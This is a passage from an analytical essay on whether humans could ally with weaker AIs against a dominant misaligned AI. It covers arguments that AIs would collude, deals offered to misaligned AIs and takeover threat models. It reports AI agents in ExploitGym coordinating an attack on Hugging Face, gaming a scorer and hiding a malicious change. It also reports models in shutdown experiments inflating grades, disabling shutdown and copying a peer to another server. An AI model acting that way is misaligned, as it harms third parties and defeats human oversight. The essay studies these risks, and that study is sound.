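A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that this gets colonial history wrong. The colonisers mostly competed with and fought each other, local peoples took sides, and their choice of ally seems to have affected how they fared. For example, the commenter said, the Cherokees did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off by playing both sides, and the commenter didn't claim that they generally had. The Cherokees did better only in comparison with those peoples, since Georgia eventually drove them out.

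Ethiopia is a stronger example for the commenter. Its emperor Menelik II bought rifles from rival European powers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam also kept its independence, though not all of its territory, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state between them to a shared border. But both countries had governments that an invader had to take seriously, so they had some leverage before they started to bargain.

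Ease of communication alone can't explain who exploits whom. Opposing lawyers talk to each other far more easily than to their clients, but they seldom conspire to rob those clients, because a client can fire his lawyer and a court can punish a lawyer who cheats. Ruthenis's argument is most convincing when the weak can't impose such penalties.

The AIs' relative strength also matters. Ruthenis assumes they are roughly equal, as the two nations are in his story. If a dominant AI is far ahead, a weaker AI is more like the tribesman. It would negotiate more slowly than the dominant AI, understand less of what was happening, and have trouble telling whether the terms were honest. A weaker AI therefore has a reason to be wary of the dominant AI under his argument, although weaker AIs would still deal more easily with one another than with people.

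### Predicting and inspecting other AIs

Ruthenis also reports two older arguments that AIs would band together, which he finds plausible but unnecessary. One starts from the idea that reasoners become more alike as they improve, because in any situation some action is the best way to reach a given goal. Extremely capable AIs might think so similarly that each could work out what the others would decide by examining its own reasoning. An AI that decided to keep an unspoken bargain could infer that the others would keep it too, while one that planned to cheat would have to expect the others to cheat. People couldn't take part, because they can't reproduce an AI's reasoning and an AI can't predict theirs by examining its own.

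The other argument is that AIs could learn to trust each other by reading each other's code. Ruthenis supposes that very capable AIs would work out how to state their own goals exactly. They could then build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals, and hand it everything they owned. People couldn't join this agreement, because they don't know how to state their own goals in code or how to check an AI's. One of the AIs could teach them, but that would only add another party to share with.

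Both arguments assume a lot about AIs' ability to agree. AIs that reason similarly but have different goals still have to choose how to split the gains, and there may be thousands of splits that all of them prefer to no deal. The ten agents who needed six resisters had the same problem, because there were 210 ways to choose the six. Ruthenis also admits that each AI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour while building it. He replies that people sometimes agree on treaties, and concludes that far more capable AIs surely could too. That is reasonable, but treaties between enemies take a long time and often fail.

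A weaker AI would get little from either method, because it might be no better than people at predicting a dominant AI or reading its code. The dominant AI could probably predict the weaker one quite well, but that would only help the dominant AI work out the least it could offer.

Another commenter doubted that AIs would have the opportunity to conspire. Most software receives a request, answers it and forgets it. An AI that worked this way might evaluate a hospital patient's treatment one moment and a building's safety the next, with no memory of either and no spare time to plot. The commenter didn't claim that this design would always prevent a conspiracy. It would also make the AI less useful, because an AI without memory between requests can't manage a project. Developers have increasingly built agents that work for hours and keep notes.

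### Partly aligned AIs

The commenter who disputed Ruthenis's history also thought he had overlooked the most likely kind of AI, one that is partly aligned. Misaligned AIs with unrelated goals have only their enemies to unite them. Partly aligned AIs all care somewhat about people, which gives them an obvious common cause, and the misaligned AIs might form a coalition in response. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thought the Axis powers would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis conceded that he had not answered the strongest argument of this kind.

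The Allies are an awkward example, since they included Stalin's Soviet Union. They were united more by a common enemy than by common values, and they quarrelled soon after defeating it. But the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army. By analogy, an AI with fairly bad goals might be a valuable ally against a worse one while the danger lasted.

For this reply to help people, at least one capable AI has to turn out partly aligned. Suppose there are five, each with a 30 per cent chance of caring about people to some extent. If the chances are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one cares. If either all five care or none do, the chance is only 30 per cent. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave a reason to expect a figure closer to 30 per cent. He wrote that even hundreds of leading companies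 would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so more companies may not bring much more variety.

### Rivals that watch or deter one another

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin, author of *AIlien Minds* (2026), would deliberately create the variety that Demski doubts we will get. In a blog post, *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he explains that he thinks the only reliable way people have found to restrain the powerful is to make them compete under rules and expose each other's faults, as courts, markets, science and elections do. He wants many separate AIs to hold each other to account in the same way, and has suggested incentives for them to do so, much as whistleblower rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing.

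Brin also hopes that AIs would choose this system for themselves. He says that open and competitive societies have produced more wealth and discovered more errors than all the societies ruled from the top combined, and that an intelligent AI would notice this. It might also infer that we see no sign of alien civilisations because most of them came under a single power and stagnated.

One of Brin's readers replied that AIs might care less about creativity than about computers and electricity, and would want to dominate others if these were scarce. The reader also pointed out that competitive economies consist largely of businesses run from the top. Brin accepts that competitive systems quickly collapse unless someone makes and enforces the rules, and he thinks AIs may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely.

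The competitors in his examples also have to satisfy ordinary people, who sit on juries, vote and choose where to shop, but competing AIs might not have to. If only AIs understood the arguments, they would compete for each other's approval, and people would benefit only if some of the AIs had another reason to side with people. Whistleblower rewards could provide that reason, as long as people could recognise a true report.

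In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), the venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggests that rival artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AIs far more capable than people at almost everything, might restrain one another even if they didn't follow rules. He compares them to the nuclear powers, which have avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other. An AI that grabbed too many resources would attract attention, and the others might attack it even if they were misaligned too. An AI might therefore keep quiet and take only what it needed.

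This sort of deterrence could protect people as a side effect. An AI that seized the power stations people depend on would become more dangerous to its rivals, so they would have reason to stop it. Britain promised to defend Belgium partly to keep a rival great power off the coast facing its own, and it went to war when Germany invaded in 1914. But rivals can also preserve the balance between them by dividing up a weak neighbour, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did to Poland between 1772 and 1795, until they had taken all its territory. Wenger admits that many AIs might join forces against humanity, though he finds it somewhat reassuring that a stable balance among them is possible.

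A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that a takeover becomes harder as everyone else's technology improves. Inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too. In a world full of capable AIs, many would have a stake in preventing a takeover. But AIs that would fight a takeover by one AI might accept a division among several, as in Poland.

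### Who can make a credible offer

In July 2025, three researchers argued about whether people could break up such a division by offering deals. They were commenting on an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The essay argued that defensive technology would give people a better chance against a hostile AI than many expect. Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose essay on Cortés appears above, and others. In its darker ending, misaligned AIs take over the world and kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo commented that the American and Chinese AIs would by then hold so much power that a deal between them would cut out the rest of the world.

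Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would be too far behind to help. Tom Davidson thought six months might not matter, because building factories and robots takes years. He said Buterin's view should make us happier about a world where only one company solves alignment. Lukas Finnveden replied that if no superintelligence was aligned, several misaligned ones would probably want to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, and would be able to.

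Davidson asked why AI systems would ally with each other rather than with some group of people. A plot among AIs requires all of them to keep quiet, since any one that sided with humans could expose the others. People can also offer an AI a deal openly. On this view, a secret plot is like Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, because it is only as safe as its least reliable member.

Finnveden supported making such offers but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were widely used, far smarter than people and driven to acquire resources. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate with each other. Davidson answered that being able to communicate would at best put the AIs on an equal footing with humans, who can talk to any AI they like.

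Davidson also argued that people are better placed to keep promises than AIs planning a takeover. People can use contracts and courts that they intend to keep using. The AIs plan to break the law and deceive people, which is a poor basis for trust. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. Robespierre, for example, sent his former ally Danton to the guillotine within five years of the storming of the Bastille.

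Finnveden answered that the AIs needn't trust each other's promises, because they could try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. He said he would think a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if someone could show that this was very hard. Davidson accepted that AIs might be more willing than people to set up such arrangements, but pointed out that people could use both these arrangements and the law.

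An AI can't now own property or sue anyone who cheats it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AIs the right to do both, and to make contracts, because they think that under present law humans and AIs each do best by disabling or destroying the other first. Without such rights, an AI would have to rely on the good faith of a few people. Finnveden thought those people would struggle to offer much without a government's help, because they couldn't by themselves grant an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to take away.

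In the same discussion, Ruthenis rejected the whole idea. Another participant had suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of everything, more than the third it would get by sharing with them. Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce the deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them, and that if they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would supply ones that didn't work.

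Ruthenis's objection is strong if the AI would be supreme after the war, but weaker if it would still need human help or have rivals. He also says little about the opposite fear, that people might cheat the AI. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI has good reason to doubt human promises, because people control so much of what it sees. For example, they could show it a forged contract, and it might not be able to tell.

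Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), finds it somewhat reassuring that an AI able to tell truth from falsehood well enough to be dangerous can also recognise some genuine offers. An AI that developers could deceive completely probably wouldn't be much of a threat. He suggests that companies make real arrangements to pay the AI and show it plenty of evidence of them. If the promise costs little to keep, this may be easier than faking all the evidence. One reader objected that a company can't guarantee what will happen in the distant future, and might damage its credibility by claiming it could.

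### How much an AI would want

Finnveden also doubted that people would ever credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources. Davidson replied that they might not have to, because an AI could be like most people, who would gain a lot from their first million dollars and much less from their hundredth. Finnveden agreed that such an AI might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet or something", but he had been talking about AIs that always want more.

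Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* roughly estimates how much people would have to offer an AI to dissuade it from attempting a takeover. Suppose people offer half of all future resources. Perhaps there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep the promise, and the AI halves that chance because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent of all future resources. That could dissuade an AI from a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success, but not from one with a 20 per cent chance. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much to prevent a risk of that size.

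Finnveden thinks such deals work better when AIs have different goals. If all AIs want the same thing and all humans want something else, and neither side ever has enough, then whatever one side gains the other loses, so they have nothing to trade. But an AI whose rivals want other things might get only a small part of what they seize, and it has as much trouble believing their promises as believing ours. Finnveden thinks humans might then become the more attractive partner with a decent amount of effort.

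He thinks a promise would add less for an AI that could be satisfied with a millionth of the universe, because it would probably get that much anyway if people survived. One person in a thousand might be grateful to an AI that had helped and give it a thousandth of their wealth, which would be roughly a millionth of everything if wealth were evenly spread. A promise could still raise the chance of payment, perhaps by 10 percentage points.

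*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful than Finnveden about credibility but more doubtful about finding terms that both sides would accept. It puts the chance of a large and obvious range of such terms at less than 80 per cent. Finnveden roughly estimates that if an AI company promised a tenth of its shares to AIs that cooperated, this might reduce the risk of a takeover by about one per cent of its present level.

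People would also have to make the offer. Even if generous deals could prevent a takeover, Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make them, because he expected people to neglect many useful precautions. AIs might blunder too, but he expected developers to keep making them smarter until they stopped blundering. Davidson accepted this, but thought a few people could make a credible offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree. Kokotajlo asked him to write a five-page story showing how people might win this way, and the discussion ended without one.

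### Whether people could tell who is honest

An AI that informs on other AIs is useful only if people believe it, and a dominant AI could have an ally accuse the one AI that was really helping people. According to Sima Qian, Qin used this tactic in 229 BC while it was conquering its neighbours. It bribed a minister in the state of Zhao to accuse Zhao's best general, Li Mu, of plotting treason. The king had Li Mu killed, and Zhao fell within months.

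Finnveden thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge which group of AIs was misaligned or which technical proposals would keep humans in charge. Davidson asked whether debate might help. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who has to follow the argument but doesn't have to find the answer alone. Finnveden expected this to fail because the AIs would know things people couldn't check, and because a long argument can contain a mistake nobody can find.

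Davidson replied that some evidence is simple, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. He granted that a cautious AI might choose only plans that another AI would find hard to explain to people, but said this would still be of some benefit because the cautious AI would have to give up all its simpler plans.

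Kokotajlo and Davidson also argued about an AI that deliberately does poor work on defences against itself. Davidson suggested asking it for the fifty most promising defences and comparing them with a list by human experts. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI, and the company could retrain it. Kokotajlo expected some people to decide that the AI was evil, but too few to persuade the rest. He said that outside experts could list ten good ways for OpenAI to avoid concentrating power in its own hands, and that quite possibly OpenAI would be pursuing none of them, but that most people wouldn't conclude the company was evil because they disagree about what it should do.

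Finnveden thought the comparison was too gloomy. He argued that if the US government and most of civil society pressed OpenAI to change, they would have a substantial effect, and that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in an equally strong position. Kokotajlo agreed, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where only a few junior employees suspected it.

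By the end, Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would become good at making deals with each other, and Finnveden accepted that an AI with modest wants might take a small offer. They still disagreed about whether people would make serious offers in time and whether evidence of a plot would be clear enough to act on. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone in charge would be looking for such evidence. Davidson is more convincing about whether AIs can trust each other, since the others never explained how a group of liars would enforce their agreement. Finnveden and Kokotajlo are more convincing about how people would respond, because people have often ignored warnings that were much easier to understand.

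### When the human side is the better bet

The memo *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* turns a self-interested AI's choice into an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that humans win if the AI works against them, and *d* the amount by which its help would raise that chance. Three values matter to the AI, each compared with a human victory that brings it nothing:

- *H* is what the humans would pay it.
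- *T* is what it would get out of a takeover by other AIs even if they paid it nothing, perhaps because it shares some of their goals.
- *B* is any payment the other AIs would add for its help.

It does better with the humans if

*Hp* > *d*(*T* − *H*) + *B*(1 − *p*).

If the AI doesn't care who wins, *T* is 0 and the condition becomes *H*(*p* + *d*) > *B*(1 − *p*). The AI multiplies each side's payment by that side's chance of winning if the AI helps and joins the side with the larger result.

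Suppose humans have a 71 per cent chance of winning if the AI sides with them and a 70 per cent chance if it sides with the other AIs. If each side values every additional unit of resources equally, humans can promise the AI up to 1/71 of everything, or about 1.4 per cent, without being worse off than if it had joined the other side. The other AIs would win 30 per cent of the time with its help and 29 per cent without, so they can promise up to 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. Each side's maximum offer, multiplied by its chance of winning, is worth 1 per cent of everything, so the AI's choice depends on whose promise it trusts more.

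Trust matters just as much if the AI's wants are modest, because either side could then easily satisfy them. The AI only has to compare how likely each side is to both win and give it what it wants. The table gives some examples.

| Humans win with its help | Humans keep their promise | Other AIs win with its help | Other AIs keep their promise | Better side, with chance of being paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
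| 71% | 50% | 30% | 50% | Humans (36% against 15%) |
| 71% | 20% | 30% | 80% | Other AIs (24% against 14%) |
| 30% | 50% | 71% | 50% | Other AIs (36% against 15%) |
| 30% | 90% | 71% | 30% | Humans (27% against 21%) |

The first and third rows show bandwagoning. When the AI trusts both sides equally, it joins the likely winner, as Walt expected very weak states to do. This makes alliances with AIs fragile, because one desertion can make a human victory look less likely, which gives other AIs more reason to desert. But anything that visibly improves people's chances, such as better security, may also bring them allies.

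*T* can make the weaker AI more or less likely to side with people. If the other AIs share some of its goals, it gains from their victory without being paid, so people would have to offer it more to win it over. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* therefore recommends giving each generation of AIs different starting goals where this is cheap, so that an AI has less to gain from its successors' victory. If the dominant AI would probably delete the weaker AI or take its computers, *T* is negative, and the weaker AI may side with people in return for very little.

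In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) think the best AIs to make deals with are misaligned enough to conspire against people but too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. An AI that could take over by itself would probably refuse any deal. They also think a suitable AI should be unlikely to create a successor that shares its goals and could take over. It has to have some basic trust in people, and want something that people can provide without giving up much and don't find abhorrent.

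These conditions are easiest to meet while AIs are at roughly human level. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* argues that such an AI would find it easier to trust people, whom it can talk to and whose promises it can read, than a future AI that has promised it nothing. But once several AIs are well above human level and could take over together, they can study one another and may find each other more reliable than humans. People who want allies among the AIs would therefore have to make their offers early, and start paying early enough for the next generation of AIs to see that they kept their word.

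## How AI systems have behaved in alliances and groups so far

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into software through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and within days hundreds were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), are the best evidence so far of what AI agents do when they unexpectedly meet.

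### Agents that found each other

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Few of the other 500 seem to have refused. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. Most of the other non-participants had probably stopped running by then. One agent called the attack malicious and decided not to join. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials.

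ExploitGym mistakenly includes impossible tasks. The agents that found the board usually had such tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An AI sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several.

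| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

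METR's investigators didn't have time to check this sorting in detail. If it is roughly right, most of the agents were in an alliance of convenience. They had the same problem and expected the same information to solve it.

But some agents helped the group in ways that an alliance of convenience wouldn't explain. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. One had promised to take part, then tried to put it off, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" the time it had left. It seems to have kept its promise after another agent pressed it. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, although each agent in the ten-agent game would prefer to do so.

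These sacrifices are weak evidence of solidarity, because many of the volunteers thought they had little to gain by deserting. They believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a way the scorer would punish. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

The agents also organised themselves quickly. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, though these didn't always work. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. A human coalition worried about forged messages would need a similar safeguard and would probably take more than five days to adopt it.

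No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. This counts against Davidson's argument that a plot among AIs is fragile because any member can expose it. But nobody had given the agents a way to report or a reason to, and they rarely thought about hiding from people. An agent with someone to contact and a reward for reporting might have behaved differently.

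About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore does not show whether models from rival companies would cooperate. No human had told these agents to work together, and under their instructions only the intended flaw would count. But one researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions.

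METR couldn't read all the records, many of which ran to millions of words, so it also used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read and summarise them. Sol often sided with the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another copy to review the case, and that copy suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change. METR saw no outright lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. People who rely on one AI to report on another could therefore get too favourable an account, even if the reporting AI doesn't intend to betray them.

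### Alliances in Diplomacy

Researchers can watch AIs form alliances more easily in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players each command a European great power and try to conquer the continent. As *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains, players need coalitions to carry out their plans or stop other players, but nothing binds them to their private agreements. They are in much the same position as states with no government above them.

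In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a version of the board game Diplomacy that ordinary language models can play without special training. In their main test, one model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. After each round of negotiation, players rated one another from −2 for an enemy to +2 for an ally.

Ratings of a player usually fell as its army grew, as Waltz would expect. But OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army and stayed on good terms with its neighbours, while Kimi-K2, the other top performer, was much less popular. This difference is closer to Walt's view that states respond to how threatening a power seems. It also suggests that an AI could grow strong without alarming others if it stayed on good terms with them. The ratings don't show whether the weaker players attacked the leader together.

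Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's alliances also held it back, by making it reluctant to take land from its allies. When they tested this by running the games without negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With negotiation, its lead had been only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The result fits their idea but doesn't prove it, because the increase in o3's lead could also be due to chance.

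Duffy and colleagues report that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another in Diplomacy without any special training. In a comparison of four models, each behaved in a characteristic way against similar opponents, but some changed their strategies dramatically against stronger ones. An ally's behavior among its equals may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act when facing a dominant AI. But Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, and people betray each other in it too, so a model that betrays its allies in the game might still be loyal elsewhere.

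Another experiment by Duffy and colleagues looked at how a coalition might break up. At the start, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of messages to win them over. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all six of the other powers. Lies and apologies changed its attitude far more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message disguised as an order from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted attitudes more than twice as far.

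In a coalition, copies of one model with the same goal are hard to bribe one by one, but they share the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. A coalition of different models might be harder to deceive all at once, though its members might also find it harder to agree.

Copies of one model compete in Diplomacy because the game gives them different countries, while copies of OpenAI's research model cooperated because they were all trying to beat the same scorer. So sharing a design doesn't seem to be enough to make AIs loyal to each other when their assignments conflict. Instructions also changed how the models played Diplomacy, which makes their play weak evidence of what they prefer. When Duffy and colleagues urged Mistral-Small to attack more, the share of its orders that kept units in place fell from 59 to 24 per cent.

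### Protecting another AI from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested whether AI models would break their instructions to save another AI, which might suggest a preference of their own. They used eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and had to grade another AI's work or manage the server that stored the other AI. If the model did its job honestly, the company would shut the other AI down. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. The researchers told it only how well it had worked with the other AI before.

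All eight models protected another AI at least some of the time. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied it to another server, or followed the rules only when they thought someone was watching. They did more for an AI that had been cooperative, but sometimes protected an uncooperative one too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when its past dealings with the other AI had been good. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31 per cent of the time when another AI was present and 1 per cent of the time when it was alone.

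Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the job openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. Refusals like this can get in the way of human oversight, but people can at least see and overrule them, which they can't do with a secretly inflated grade.

Earlier studies had found AIs scheming to avoid shutdown. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of this behaviour to prompts that stressed how important the AI's goal was, and that it almost disappeared without such prompts. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

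A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the most dramatic original figure, was the least stable, with rates that differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results from their original ones when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

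The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and kept everything else the same. Song's team had not yet tried this when Kahn interviewed her. Across four models, the human got about as much illicit help as the AI had. This matters more for coalitions than the original finding does, because it suggests that the models were protecting a colleague and would do so whether or not it was an AI.

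The comparison could still have missed a modest preference for AIs. With 50 runs on each side, two rates near 50 per cent can differ by almost 20 percentage points by chance. The replication gives 50 runs in its text but 100 in a table, and with 100 the margin would be about 14 points. The comparison also tested only cases in which the model learned about its colleague from a stored memory.

These experiments varied how cooperative the other AI had been but not which company had made it, so they can't show whether a model would do more for its own copies than for a competitor's product. They suggest that AIs may be poor at monitoring each other. A coalition that used AIs to monitor a dominant AI would have to worry about inflated grades, even if the monitors graded people just as leniently.

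### A preference for AI-written text

An AI could also favour other AIs without knowing it. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues asked language models to choose between products, scientific papers and other things based on written descriptions, one by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In case the AI's descriptions were simply better, human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The researchers counted a model as biased only if it picked the AI's text more often than the human judges did, and most of the models were biased by this measure.

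Laurito and colleagues worry that AIs which choose suppliers or job applicants could discriminate against people in general. But the models were judging texts, and nobody had asked them to take a side. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had found that models prefer their own writing, so the bias towards model-written text might have been favouritism towards copies of themselves. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results to check whether models picked their own writing more often than other models picked it. It found no detectable difference, and it attributes the bias to a taste that the models share.

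People can partly get around such a preference by asking an AI to polish their writing, but it could still do harm in a negotiation. A weaker AI comparing an offer from a human government with one from a dominant AI may find the dominant AI's offer more convincing because of its style, even if the terms are worse. Short offers in a fixed format, with the amounts and guarantees in the same places, would reduce the effect of style.

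### Testing a real choice of sides

None of these AIs had to choose between siding with humans and siding with a dominant AI, the choice on which a mixed coalition would depend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and no stronger AI was competing with humans for their help. Duffy's games had no human side. The AI facing shutdown in Potter's experiments needed rescuing, whereas a dominant AI could make threats and offer rewards. Potter's team has since made models choose between another AI and a human partner, which is closer, but the other AI is still a peer.

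A better experiment would have three parties. A group of people and a much more capable AI would compete to control the computers and power supply of a simulated country. A weaker AI would run enough of the machines for its help to change each side's chances. Both sides could talk to it privately and make it offers. The rules would state that if the stronger AI won, the people would have no further say in what happened. The experimenters would record what the weaker AI did with its machines, because it might not keep its promises.

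They would then change one thing at a time:

- The stronger AI could be a more capable version of the weaker one, a different model from the same company, or a rival company's model.
- With the weaker AI's help, the people could have a 70 per cent chance of winning or a 30 per cent chance.
- The instructions could assign the weaker AI to the people or leave it free to choose.
- In some games, a second group of people would replace the stronger AI, with the same strength and the same offers.

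The last change matters most. Suppose the weaker AI joins the stronger party 60 per cent of the time when that party is an AI. If it joins a stronger group of people just as often, it is probably bandwagoning, but if it joins them only 30 per cent of the time, it has some preference for AIs. If it stays with the weaker people only when its instructions tell it to, the coalition depends on keeping the dominant AI from changing those instructions.

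The experimenters would need about 390 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 55 per cent. There are 12 combinations with a stronger AI and four with a stronger group of people, so they would need more than 6,000 games in total. People couldn't play that many, so the experimenters would have to script the human side in most of them and use a smaller number of live games as a check.

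Making the stakes real would be harder. A model that thinks it is playing a game may stay loyal because it gives up nothing, or betray its allies because nobody is harmed. The experimenters could offer a real reward, such as a donation to a cause the model chooses, and keep a public record of the payments. They could also hide smaller versions of the choice in ordinary-looking office work, as Potter's team did. They would have to repeat the experiment for each new generation of models, because an AI that sides with people when it is weak may choose differently once it is strong enough to expect a better offer.

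## Why a coalition may fail when the capability gap is very large

A dominant AI that was far enough ahead could defeat a coalition of every person and every weaker AI, even if all of them stayed loyal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI much smarter than people would gain a lead this large, which he called a decisive strategic advantage.

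Bostrom thought that whether one project gets far ahead of its rivals depends mainly on how quickly the AI improves. If it went from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within days, one project would probably lead alone, because rivals seldom finish within days of each other. If the change took decades, several projects would probably share the lead. He also pointed out that a leader may not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and might have been able to use force to stop others from getting them, but it didn't try. Bostrom suspected that an AI would have fewer of the doubts and internal quarrels that hold governments back.

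*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the military advantage that some people expect the leader in AI to gain. In their view, the leader's AI would design cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, huge swarms of coordinated drones, and defences that can shoot down nuclear missiles. The leader could then disarm everyone else with little harm to itself. The missile defences may matter most to a coalition, because a few dozen nuclear warheads now make even a superpower careful. Most of these people imagine a government in charge of the AI, but a misaligned AI could use the same weapons for itself.

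An AI could gain this advantage in several ways, and some of them don't require it to be vastly superior at the start.

### Options the weak cannot foresee

The basic worry, as a book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts it, is that our intelligence let us replace chimpanzees and other animals, so a smarter AI might replace us. If all the world's chimpanzees, perhaps a few hundred thousand, united against humanity, they would combine their strength but still not know what to attack. A group of them can kill an unarmed person, but they are in danger mostly from logging, roads, hunting and disease, and they have no idea who decides where a road goes.

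Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity would have no chance against a superintelligent AI (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025, chapter "We'd Lose"). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports that they compare the fight to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. The AI could draw on areas of science that people don't yet understand. The cavalry's officers might prepare for better cannon, but they would have no reason to prepare for an air strike. Calling up every other regiment in Europe would only give the aircraft more targets.

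The book also has a parable about gods who sponsor different species in a contest. When the ape-god claims to be winning, the scorpion-god points out that apes have no claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see how an ape's body would produce rocket fuel. They judge the apes by the weapons they already know. People who ask exactly how an AI would defeat them may be making the same mistake. Abram Demski, commenting on Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, argued that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any people could describe, so showing that particular methods would fail proves little.

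Chess partly supports Demski's argument. Someone who plays a top chess program can be sure they will lose without being able to predict how. But the same program may lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen, so better planning doesn't always make up for a bad position. Without some evidence of how far ahead the AI would be, an appeal to unforeseeable methods can support almost any prediction.

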